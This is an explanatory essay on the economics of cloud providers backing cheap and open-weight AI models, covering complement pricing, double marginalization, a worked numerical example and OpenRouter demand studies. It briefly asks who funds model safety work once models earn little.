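# Why Cloud Providers Back Cheap and Open AI Models, and What It Means for Model Safety: the "Commoditize Your Complement" Argument

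## What does "commoditize your complement" mean, and how does it apply to AI?

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an AI model for writing software and doing office tasks, and let anyone download it. Amazon also rents out the computers needed to run such a model, and it charges customers who run Ergo on them for the text it reads and writes. The company can therefore give the model away and still make money running it, as Ina Fried pointed out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026).

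"Commoditize your complement" describes a strategy for a company that sells one of two products people use together. The company tries to make the other product cheap and interchangeable so that people want more of both, and it profits from the one it still sells. Technology writers have used the idea to explain why firms gave away web browsers, programming tools and, more recently, AI models, and it may be why cloud providers back cheap and open models. This matters for AI safety because somebody has to pay for making a model safe, and a model that sells for little more than it costs to supply leaves little money for that work.

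### Spolsky's argument

The phrase goes back to *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, on his blog Joel on Software. Spolsky had noticed that large public companies were paying programmers to write open-source software, which anyone can copy and use for free. He believed the companies were still seeking profit, and he turned to introductory economics for an explanation.

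A complement is a product that people use together with another, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people book hotel rooms there. A substitute is a product that people might buy instead of another. When beef gets more expensive, chicken farmers sell more chicken. To commoditize a product is to turn it into a commodity, which means that buyers regard it as the same whoever makes it and choose on price alone. Sellers then undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit. The gap between the price and that cost is the margin, so commodity sellers have thin margins.

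Spolsky argues that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so a company gains from having its complements as cheap as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, so he concludes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." How much a company gains depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. Economists measure this response as price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price.

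His best-known example is Microsoft and the makers of personal computers. IBM built its PC in the early 1980s from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual describing how they connected, so that other firms would make memory cards, disk drives and printers for it. They did, and add-ons became cheap commodities, which made the PC more attractive. IBM licensed the PC's operating system from Microsoft, which made sure the licence was not exclusive. Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers then used IBM's manual to build legal copies of the PC, and Microsoft sold the same operating system to all of them. The PC itself became a commodity, with falling prices and margins so thin that manufacturers struggled to make any profit. Every PC still needed an operating system, and Microsoft had that market largely to itself.

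The other example is IBM two decades later, when it was spending millions on open-source software. By then, Spolsky argued, IBM was turning into a consulting company. Businesses hire consultants to install and adapt large software systems, so consulting and business software are complements. A customer who pays less for the software has more reason and more money to hire consultants. Paying programmers to write free software was the cheapest way for IBM to lower the price of business software.

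Spolsky hedged this argument more than people who repeat the slogan tend to. He inferred each company's motives from what it sold, without internal documents, and he conceded that Netscape's management may not have known what it was doing when it opened its browser's code. He also thought Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, had hurt itself with Java, which commoditized Sun's own product by letting programs run on any maker's machine. He argued that software can easily commoditize hardware but that the reverse is "incredibly hard", because people dislike changing programs even when the new one is free, and a free program is not truly a commodity until switching is no trouble.

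That last caution matters for cloud companies because their business is renting out hardware. Matt Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* (2021) argued that the opposite was now true. Microsoft had made hardware the commodity in the PC era, but in the cloud era hardware was commoditizing software. Whether this holds for AI depends on how easily one model can be swapped for another, which customers' behavior will show.

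### From a pricing rule to a defence against monopoly

The essayist Gwern Branwen extended the idea in *Laws of Tech*. Spolsky thought mostly in pairs of products, while Branwen starts from a stack of layers that are all necessary to the final product, with none sufficient alone. A smartphone, for example, needs a radio, an operating system and apps. Buyers won't pay more than the phone is worth to them, and suppliers can't sell below cost for long. Within those limits, the split between suppliers isn't fixed, and most of the money goes to whichever supplier has no close rival.

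On this account, a company in such a stack does best if it dominates one layer and fosters so much competition in the layers above and below that no rival monopolist can emerge there. Prices in those layers fall to cost, the whole product gets cheaper, and the dominant company collects most of the benefit. Branwen compares this ideal position to being an arms dealer who sells to all sides. The company could get a similar result by owning every layer, but that takes far more capital, and it would face specialised competitors at each level. Releasing a piece of software for free is often cheaper.

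Part of the benefit is defensive. Andy Matuschak's notes, *Commoditize your complement*, explain that firms that earn little in a neighbouring layer find it harder to expand into yours. Spolsky's version of the theory requires the free product to bring in extra sales, whereas in Branwen's it may be worth the expense even if sales stay flat, provided it stops a supplier from becoming powerful enough to dictate prices. Branwen's broader version covers more cases but is harder to refute, since almost any free release weakens some other firm.

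Branwen thinks that Spolsky probably drew on *Information Rules*, a 1999 business book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, though Spolsky does not cite it. This is likely, because Varian was already teaching a related idea. His course slides, *The Information Economy* (Varian, 1998), told students that a firm needs a strategy for "complementors", the makers of its complements, as well as for competitors. Parker and Van Alstyne (2000), in *Information Complements, Substitutes, and Strategic Product Design*, then modelled how a firm can profit from giving a product away. They found that a free complement can raise the firm's own profits and a free substitute can lower a competitor's. A free AI model from a cloud company may do both, because it is a complement to rented computers and a substitute for the models that other firms sell.

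Branwen's two AI examples suggest that whether a company gains from backing free models depends largely on what else it sells. CoreWeave rents out graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run. When OpenAI kept its GPT-3 model to itself, CoreWeave became an early funder of EleutherAI, a research group trying to build a free equivalent. If the group succeeded, more people would need processors. Stability AI, by contrast, commoditized its only valuable product when it funded and released image-generating models, including Stable Diffusion. Few customers wanted its paid hosting or custom work, and the gains went to specialised rivals, hobbyists and cut-price processor rental firms.

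### Weights, tokens and hosting

A model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, under a licence that may set conditions. Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026), presents the release as a way for customers to run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell closed models. According to Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, closed models generally cost more and allow less customisation but come ready to use, while many in the industry regard open models as less secure.

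Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Sellers usually bill for it by the million tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes, so a programmer who gives it 100,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back pays 10 cents for the reading and 3 cents for the writing. Model hosting means running a model on one's own machines and selling access to it, which some licences call "model as a service". *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon hosts Ergo on Bedrock, its inference service, and that customers can also download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models.

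*Information Rules*, as MDWiki describes it, is about goods with a high cost for the first copy and a low cost for every later one, such as a music CD. A model's weights fit that description, since training is expensive and copying a file is cheap. But the older theory needs one adjustment for AI, because every token a model processes or generates takes processor time and electricity. Users of a free model therefore still need computing power, far more than users of a free word processor ever did, which makes computing an unusually close complement. That computing need not be Amazon's, because a customer may run the downloaded weights on a rival's machines. According to Fried, Amazon responds by designing its chips and models together so that Ergo runs especially well on its own cloud.

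### Who earns what

In a bulletin on the largest firms in the AI supply chain, the Bank for International Settlements (2026) describes the business as a stack of five layers. From bottom to top, they are chips and other hardware, data centres and cloud services, training data, models, and the applications people use. Firms in different layers earn very different amounts.

Nvidia dominates chips. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers paid. The largest cloud companies accounted for more than half of its data-centre sales, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

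Those cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Alibaba in China. According to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026), its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had quarterly sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion, a margin of 39 percent. AWS accounted for over 60 percent of the whole company's operating income. The margin somewhat overstates how profitable the business is, because operating income reflects the cost of new data centres only gradually. Over the preceding twelve months, Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more than it took in, mostly because of AI investment. That gives it a strong incentive to keep its machines busy. Amazon also has a motive to commoditize Nvidia's chips, and it designs AI chips of its own, called Trainium.

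It is harder to tell whether AI models have become commodities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue alongside a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is misleading, because *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces it to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes due to turn into shares after its own value had risen. Cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. A commodity seller's accounts would not look like this, and anyone who claims that models have already become commodities has to explain them. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so much of what the best models earn will go to cloud providers and chip makers.

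Applications and distribution are at the top. Distribution means already having a product that customers use, such as a search engine, an office suite or a social network, through which a company can offer them new products. Google and Meta earn most of their money here, from advertising. For them, a model can change from a complement to a substitute. Branwen gives the example of Google, where a better model improves search until people ask the model instead and stop seeing the ads.

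A cloud company that followed Branwen's advice would want many good models, none of them indispensable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects something similar. He predicted on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call that six to eight frontier models would be of comparable quality within two to three years, and that most businesses would use several, sometimes inside a single application, according to Bao Yilong's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Jassy thought Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. Bedrock already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside Amazon's own. If customers do mix models so freely, Spolsky's worry about switching costs matters much less. But Jassy was talking to investors about a product his company sells, and Amazon could profit from competition among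 its model suppliers without having caused it.

### Where safety comes in

Model-level safety means training a model to behave safely, testing it for dangerous abilities, and building safeguards into its weights. Platform-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and customer checks that a host places around a model without changing it. The difference matters most for open weights, because someone can download the model and run it on their own computer without the host's safeguards.

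Most model-level safety work, like training, is a first-copy cost, which the developer pays before the first sale and has to recover from the margin on later use. Hosts that did not train the model have no such cost to recover, and competition among them can push the price of inference down to the cost of running the machines. Branwen noticed more generally that firms in a commoditized layer earn too little to finance research, even research that the dominant company wants, which is why Apple has had to lend money to its hardware suppliers. A cloud company that gets the cheap models it wants may likewise have to pay for their safety work itself, or the work may go unfunded.

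Does the wish for cheap complements explain why cloud providers release AI models, host them and cut their prices? And if models end up earning little, who pays to make them safe?

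## When does a cheaper model raise a cloud provider's profit?

A cheaper model raises a cloud provider's profit if the provider can sell more computing at a worthwhile margin, or if it can raise its own price to capture what customers save on the model. A provider that can do neither gains nothing, even if models and computing are close complements. This theory is much older than the computer industry.

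### Two sellers, one final price

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out how two monopolists price products that people use together. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (reprinted in part in 2008), he imagined one firm that owns all the copper and another that owns all the zinc. The metals cost nothing to produce and are useful only for making brass. Buyers care only about the price of brass, and each firm sets its own price while taking the other's as given. Cournot proved that the two firms earn equal profits and that brass costs more than it would if one firm owned both metals. A merger would therefore help buyers as well as the firms, whereas a merger between two sellers of the same metal hurts buyers. Adding more components, each with its own monopolist, raises the price further.

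When two monopolists sell products that are used together, they set prices too high even for their own good, because each ignores the sales that the other loses to its markup. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, gives the example of two local monopolists, one selling peanut butter and the other jelly, whose customers always eat the two together in equal amounts. A jar of either costs $2 to make and sells for $4, and each firm sells 2 million jars for a profit of $4 million. If the jelly maker alone cut its price to $3.20, both firms would sell 2.6 million jars, but its own profit would fall to $3.12 million, so neither firm wants to cut first. If both cut their prices to $3.60, sales would rise by the same amount and each would earn $4.16 million.

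Economists call this double marginalization, because two sellers each add a margin to one final product. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) credits the idea to a 1950 paper by Spengler, in which the sellers set prices in sequence, as a manufacturer and a retailer do. The usual remedies are a merger or an agreement on prices. Commoditizing the complement is more aggressive, since one seller removes the other's margin and keeps its own.

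### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary money units. Each piece of finished work needs one unit of a model and one unit of computing. The quantity sold is Q = 100 − (model price + computing price), so nobody buys at a combined price of 100, and each cut of 1 in that price adds one sale. Computing costs the cloud provider 20 a unit. Once trained, the model costs its developer nothing to supply, because the computing price already covers the computing it runs on.

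| Market | Combined price | Units sold | Cloud's margin | Cloud's profit | Model firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two monopolists | 73.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 711 | 711 |
| 2. Monopoly cloud, free model | 60 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 3a. Competitive clouds, monopoly model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 3b. Competitive clouds, free model | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Capacity of 26.7 units, free model | 73.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 0 |
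| 5a. Cloud's margin limited to 10, monopoly model | 65 | 35 | 10 | 350 | 1,225 |
| 5b. Cloud's margin limited to 10, free model | 30 | 70 | 10 | 700 | 0 |

In the first case, the model firm and the cloud are both monopolists. The model's price is *a* and the cloud's margin is *c*, so computing sells for 20 + *c* and sales are 80 − *a* − *c*. The cloud's profit is its margin times its sales, *c* × (80 − *a* − *c*). For any given *a*, the margin and sales add up to 80 − *a*, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the cloud sets its margin at half of 80 − *a*. By the same reasoning, the model firm sets its price at half of 80 − *c*. Both conditions hold only when *a* and *c* are each 26.7, which gives each firm a profit of 711.

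Suppose an equally good free model appears. The cloud raises its margin to 40, but customers still pay less in total than before, so they buy 40 units and the cloud earns 1,600. It sells more and charges more, as Spolsky predicted. Its profit rises by 889, so it would pay up to that amount to get the free model created.

Most of that gain, 711, is profit transferred from the model firm. Only the other 178 is new profit, which comes from ending double marginalization. The cloud could also have reached 1,600 by buying the model firm, but its owners would have wanted at least 711. Creating a free model is the better choice if the cloud can do it for less than that. However, it would have to spend the money again whenever paid models became enough better than the free one that customers were willing to pay for them.

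The value of a free model to the cloud also depends on who sets prices first. If the model firm commits to its price first, as in Spengler's version, it charges 40 and leaves the cloud with a margin of 20 and a profit of 400. A free model then raises the cloud's profit by 1,200. If the cloud moves first, it earns 800 without a free model, and a free model adds 800.

The third case shows why a firm needs market power in its own layer to profit from a cheaper model. When many cloud providers sell identical computing and can add machines freely, competition holds the price at 20. A free model doubles their sales, but their profit stays at zero. Customers get the whole benefit, so no provider has a reason to pay for the model.

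Data centres take time to build, however, so suppose the cloud can supply only the 26.7 units it sold at the start. A free model cannot increase its sales, but customers are still willing to pay 73.3 for the finished work, and the cloud can now charge that whole amount for computing. Its profit doubles to 1,422 because it has taken over the model's margin. A cloud can therefore get four-fifths of the gain from a free model without selling any extra units, so testing the argument requires looking at computing prices as well as volumes.

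Cournot described the same effect in reverse. When the makers of one component cannot expand production, a tax on the other component lowers the price of theirs, even though they sell as much as before. His result is for competitive producers, so limited capacity can have the same effect as market power. Many small clouds running at full capacity would also earn a combined 1,422 from a free model, until someone built more capacity.

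Cournot also found that when capacity is tight, the split of profit between the two monopolists can be indeterminate. If the cloud in the example had only 20 units, the combined price would be 80, leaving 60 a unit above cost for them to divide. Any division that gave each of them between 20 and 40 a unit would be stable, so the cloud's profit could be anywhere from 400 to 800. Cournot thought such indeterminacy could not survive in a real market, but between one large cloud and one large AI developer, it might mean that the split depends on bargaining. If the model were free, the cloud would get all 1,200.

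### When the cloud owns part of the model firm

Few clouds are pure monopolists or perfect competitors. In the fifth case, rivals would take the cloud's customers if it charged more than 30 for computing, which limits its margin to 10. The model firm's best price is then 35. A free model lowers the combined price from 65 to 30 and doubles sales from 35 units to 70, so the cloud's profit rises from 350 to 700, while the model firm loses 1,225. The cloud's whole gain comes from extra sales because it cannot raise its margin. If customers had still bought only 35 units, they would have kept all the savings and the cloud would have gained nothing.

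The model firm loses three and a half times as much as the cloud gains, which matters because large cloud companies own stakes in AI developers. A cloud that owns a share *s* of the model firm earns 350 + 1,225*s* when the model is expensive and 700 when it is free. The cloud therefore earns more when the model is expensive if *s* is above 350/1,225, or 28.6 percent.

The same steps give a general rule. Let competition limit the cloud's margin to *m*, where *m* is below 26.7. The model firm's price and its sales must then add up to 80 − *m*, so it does best by making each of them (80 − *m*)/2. Its profit is the square of that number, and the cloud's profit is *m*(80 − *m*)/2. A free model doubles sales to 80 − *m*, so the cloud gains another *m*(80 − *m*)/2. Dividing this gain by the model firm's profit gives the threshold:

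*s* = 2*m* / (80 − *m*)

A cloud provider with a margin of 5 prefers an expensive model once it owns more than 13.3 percent of the firm that makes it. At a margin of 20, the threshold is 66.7 percent. The threshold reaches 100 percent at a margin of 26.7, which is the margin a monopoly cloud would choose, so a monopoly cloud prefers a free model at any stake short of full ownership. Competition in computing lowers a cloud provider's margin and therefore lowers the threshold.

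These percentages should not be applied to real companies, because they depend heavily on the shape of demand. With the straight-line demand used here, customers become less sensitive to price as work gets cheaper. A one percent price cut raises sales by about 1.9 percent when the combined price is 65, but by only 0.4 percent when it is 30. If the same cut instead raised sales by 2 percent at every price, and the cloud provider's margin were still 10, the model firm would charge 30. A free model would then quadruple sales, and the cloud provider's gain would equal the model firm's entire profit. Even a cloud provider that owned 90 percent of the model firm would prefer the free model. The result depends most on how customers respond to prices well below those they pay now, where evidence is hardest to get.

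The calculation also assumes that owning a stake does not change how the cloud prices its own product. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* (Hunold and Stahl, 2016) shows why it might. In its example, two competing retailers buy from the same supplier at 100 a unit, and one of them acquires a quarter of the supplier's profits without gaining control. That retailer now earns money when a customer buys from its rival, so it has less reason to keep its own price low. The supplier can also raise its price to that retailer to about 133, because the retailer gets a quarter of the money back. Consumers pay more as a result, whereas a controlling stake would lower prices.

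Cloud companies resemble these retailers when they resell the same developer's models. If several of them hold small stakes in that developer, they may compete less fiercely and may be able to earn higher margins. Hunold and Stahl acknowledge that such stakes had no effect on prices in earlier economic models by Flath and by Greenlee and Raskovich, which made different assumptions about how the firms compete.

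### When rivals share the benefit

Everyone can use a free model, including other clouds. Suppose that several clouds share the market in the fifth case, each with a margin of 10. Together they gain 350 from a free model, but a cloud with 40 percent of the market gains only 140. If the model cost 200 to create, the clouds would profit as a group, but that cloud would lose money if it paid alone, so each would prefer that another pay.

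A cloud can recover the cost of a free model if the model also brings in customers. If the same cloud's share rose from 40 to 50 percent, its profit would rise from 140 to 350, and the gain of 210 would cover the cost. Amazon's effort to make Ergo run especially well on its own chips makes sense for this reason. A large market share also helps, so the biggest providers have the most reason to pay for free models.

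Whether customers stay depends partly on whether what they have learned also helps them use a competitor's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that faces a new competitor after customers have adapted its model to their needs. Some of the knowledge built up around an open model is public, such as tools and published adaptations, and makes a competitor's model easier to adopt later. Other knowledge is specific to one customer and applies only to the model family it already uses, which encourages that customer to stay. The public part can be very large; Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Alibaba charges for hosting Qwen on its own cloud, but it cannot keep all the benefits of that shared work to itself.

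A cheaper complement can also be a worse one. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), a provider supplies both a model and the computing for it to two firms that sell competing applications. The firms pay the provider to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. When they compete harder on price, they earn less from each improvement and may buy less fine-tuning, so the provider's profit can fall even though customers pay less for the applications. In the paper's analysis, harder competition on quality always raises the provider's profit. The worked example leaves out any loss of quality by assuming that the free model is as good as the one it replaces.

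### The "one monopoly profit" objection

Economists associated with the University of Chicago made a related argument in debates over antitrust law. They held that a monopolist of one layer can usually collect all the available profit through its own price, so it gains nothing by controlling the next layer as well. This holds in the example, where a monopoly cloud earns 1,600 when models are free and would still earn 1,600 if it also had a monopoly on models.

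*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) explains the logic with a game console. If each console owner gets $100 of value from games when game makers compete, but only $70 when one company has a monopoly on games, then the monopoly lowers what people will pay for the console by $30. A console maker that earned $20 per customer from its games monopoly would therefore lose $10 per customer overall, so it does better to leave the games to others and charge more for the console.

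This theory partly supports the commoditize argument, since both imply that a monopolist wants its complements to be cheap and good. It also challenges the argument, because if competition among independent developers is already pushing the price of models down to cost, a cloud gets that benefit without doing anything, and spending money on another free model would be wasteful. The strategy is profitable only if models would otherwise carry a substantial margin. The theory also gives a cloud no reason to drive independent model firms out of business, since the cloud profits from whatever they do well.

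A cloud provider and a model firm that both charge a markup might also avoid double marginalization by contract. In the example of the two monopolists, the model firm could set the combined price and give the cloud 70 percent of the revenue. Because the model firm has no costs of its own, it would maximise revenue by charging 50 and selling 50 units. The cloud would receive 1,750 and spend 1,000 on computing, leaving it with 750, and the model firm would also keep 750. Both would earn more than the 711 they made separately, and customers would pay 50 instead of 73.3. Double marginalization alone is therefore a weak reason to give a model away. The cloud has a stronger reason, which is that a free model would bring it a profit of 1,600.

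Contracts of this kind can still leave a profitable service unsupplied. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) models a firm that sells a model's answers and a cloud that sells it computing, each maximizing its own profit. It compares paying the cloud by the hour of processor time, by a fixed fee for capacity, and by a share of revenue. A service that would be profitable for the two companies together can go unsupplied because the contract leaves one of them with a loss. Under a fixed fee, for example, a version of the model that does little computing may bring in too little revenue to cover the model firm's costs, while a version that does a lot may cost the cloud too much to run. A cloud that provides its own model avoids this problem.

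Its own model can be useful even if hardly anyone chooses it. Farrell and Katz (1999), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, study a monopolist of one component that also makes its own version of the other component and competes there with independent firms. They prove that the monopolist does at least as well by selling its version at cost as at any other price. It makes no profit on that version, but it forces a better independent product to sell for less, which they call a "price squeeze". (They also find that a squeeze can weaken the independents' incentive to invest.)

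In the worked example, suppose the monopoly cloud offers a free model that customers value at 15 less per unit than the independent one. The independent firm can then charge no more than 15. The cloud raises its margin to 32.5 and its profit from 711 to about 1,056, although every customer still uses the independent model. A cloud's model can therefore be a good investment even if few customers use it, which makes the strategy hard to judge from usage figures.

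Some evidence suggests that open models work this way. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open release can limit what a closed provider charges even if the open model has no market share, because customers could switch to it. Its example is the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer charged roughly a twentieth of the price of a comparable OpenAI model. Industry reports said that DeepSeek had been the reference point for prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. These reports make it hard to separate DeepSeek's influence from that of falling costs.

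The "one monopoly profit" theory has well-known exceptions with differing implications. Farrell and Weiser list eight, including price regulation. When regulators limited what AT&T could charge for local telephone service, the company could not capture the full value of cheap telephones through its service price, so it had reason to charge inflated prices for the telephones. Competition that limits a cloud's margin has a similar effect. If competition held the margin to 10, a cloud that owned the model firm outright could earn 1,600 in total by charging 30 for the model, compared with 700 if the model were free. The ownership threshold is an example of this exception, and it suggests that clouds facing strong competition should be trying to own valuable models.

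A monopolist may also want to control a complement to charge different customers different markups. Farrell and Weiser suggest this is one reason cable companies resisted video streaming over their own internet connections. Streaming made the connections more valuable but threatened the high markups on premium channels. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes a provider that sells model access to independent application makers while running its own application. The provider can give the independents slower or less reliable service, which wins customers for its own application but loses access fees if the independents leave. This is profitable when the application's margin is high, the access price is low, and the independents have no alternative provider. A cloud in this position might welcome cheap models from others and still treat applications built on them unfairly.

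The threat of future competition is the exception that most favours commoditizing. Netscape's web browser was at first a complement to Microsoft's Windows, but programs written for it could eventually have run on any operating system, so Microsoft set out to exclude the browser. A model firm could similarly threaten a cloud provider if it attracted enough customers that it could build its own data centres and sell to them directly. *Laws of Tech* describes this defensive motive, which could make a free model worth more to a cloud provider than the 889 justified in the monopoly example.

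## Do customers buy more computing when models get cheaper?

Customers are using far more AI as its price falls, but nobody has shown that lower prices cause most of that growth, or that computing sales grow as fast as token use. The best available estimate suggests that a one percent fall in price raises total use by less than one percent in the short run.

Many investors expect a stronger response. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Phillips reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that optimists about AI shares cite this effect, now known as the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox, when token prices fall.

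### Spending and computing can move in opposite directions

A price cut raises total spending only when the elasticity is above one. Suppose the price of a token halves. If the elasticity is one, customers use twice as many tokens and spend the same amount. If it is two, they use four times as many and spend twice as much. If it is one half, they use about 41 percent more and spend 29 percent less.

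A cloud provider cares more about how much computing it sells, which depends on why tokens got cheaper. If they got cheaper because the model's developer gave up its margin, each token still needs as much computing as before, so any increase in token use means more computing sold. In the earlier example where competition limits the cloud's margin to 10, a free model doubled sales of computing even though customers' total spending fell from 2,275 to 2,100.

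If tokens get cheaper because a new model needs half as much computing for each one, customers have to use twice as many to keep the cloud provider's computing sales from falling. Those sales rise only if the elasticity is above one. This is the case Jevons described, and it requires a stronger response from customers than the "commoditize your complement" argument does.

Price cuts from lower margins and price cuts from lower running costs happen at once, and outsiders can rarely separate them. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, about five weeks after announcing it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that Luna would have compared badly with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. That suggests OpenAI accepted a lower margin because of competition, but it may also have found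 a cheaper way to run the model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices in May 2024. Du's statistical test can show that the pace changed around then, but not why.

### The best estimate so far

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly customers respond to price, using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection.

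Better models cost more and attract more customers, so comparing different models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The economists therefore compared companies that host the same open-weight model, which differ mainly in price and quality of service. They measured how each host's daily tokens changed as hosts changed their prices, entered the market or left it.

They found an elasticity of 0.55 before allowing for differences between models and 1.08 after. Their preferred estimate was 1.11, which comes from comparing hosts of the same model on the same day and allowing for lasting differences between hosts. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

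Even the estimate of 1.11 overstates how much lower prices increase total use. If a developer moves from one host to another that has cut its price, but uses no more tokens than before, the estimate still counts the new host's gain as a response to price. OpenRouter's software makes some of these moves automatically, because it takes price into account when choosing a host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, which counts against a Jevons effect in the short run. Of the four researchers, one works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft, which would both gain from the opposite result.

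The blogger whoisnnamdi also used OpenRouter data in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* and found an elasticity of almost exactly one. At that elasticity, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged, so whoisnnamdi calls price competition "zero-sum".

These estimates capture how customers react within days. An earlier paper by Fradkin, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), warned that they may react more strongly to lasting price cuts as computing capacity grows. Companies need time to decide where AI is useful and to rebuild their work around it, and that costs much more than the tokens used in a trial. Economists at a workshop described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concluded that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions to automate. AI developers are paying part of these costs. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers adopt its models,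 according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

New releases are a rougher test of whether cheap models add to total use. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but less capable than the best models, seemed to add to total use without taking customers from other models. This supports the commoditize argument only weakly, because some of Flash's users may have moved to OpenRouter from other sellers, or a large new developer may have joined OpenRouter at the same time.

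### Why a large discount won few customers

Customers save money with a cheap model only if they use it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that open models handled about a fifth of the tokens but brought in only 4 percent of the revenue. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

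Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on GPQA, a common test made up of graduate-level science questions, and the best open models usually caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5.

Some customers paid more for models that scored lower. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than comparable closed ones.

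The paper lists possible reasons why customers stay with more expensive models, but does not test them. Standard tests may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability. Companies that have adapted their prompts and software to one model would have to redo that work if they switched. Some customers may want a large, established seller they can hold legally responsible. Others may distrust Chinese models, not know about the cheaper option, or wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors.

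Nagle and Yue calculate that switching to better and cheaper open models would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. The figure is rough because they extrapolated from a marketplace with about 1 percent of the market. The calculation also assumes that customers would use the same number of tokens after switching, so cloud providers would sell more computing only if customers spent some of the savings on more tokens.

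Customers have since become much more willing to use open models. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open models accounted for about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. By July 2026 the share was 69 percent, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Their share of spending is probably much smaller. At Nagle and Yue's 2025 prices, 69 percent of tokens would bring in about 22 percent of revenue. In an updated paper published in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still found open models to be about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to try different models, so open models may be less popular elsewhere.

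### The price of a given ability and the price customers pay

How fast prices have fallen depends on what you compare. The research group Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a test. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across different tests and scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with the fastest declines in the most recent data, which ran to early 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

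The average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens in 2025, because customers kept moving to more capable models. Token use grew enormously that year, so a lower average price can't explain the growth, but getting better models for the same price might.

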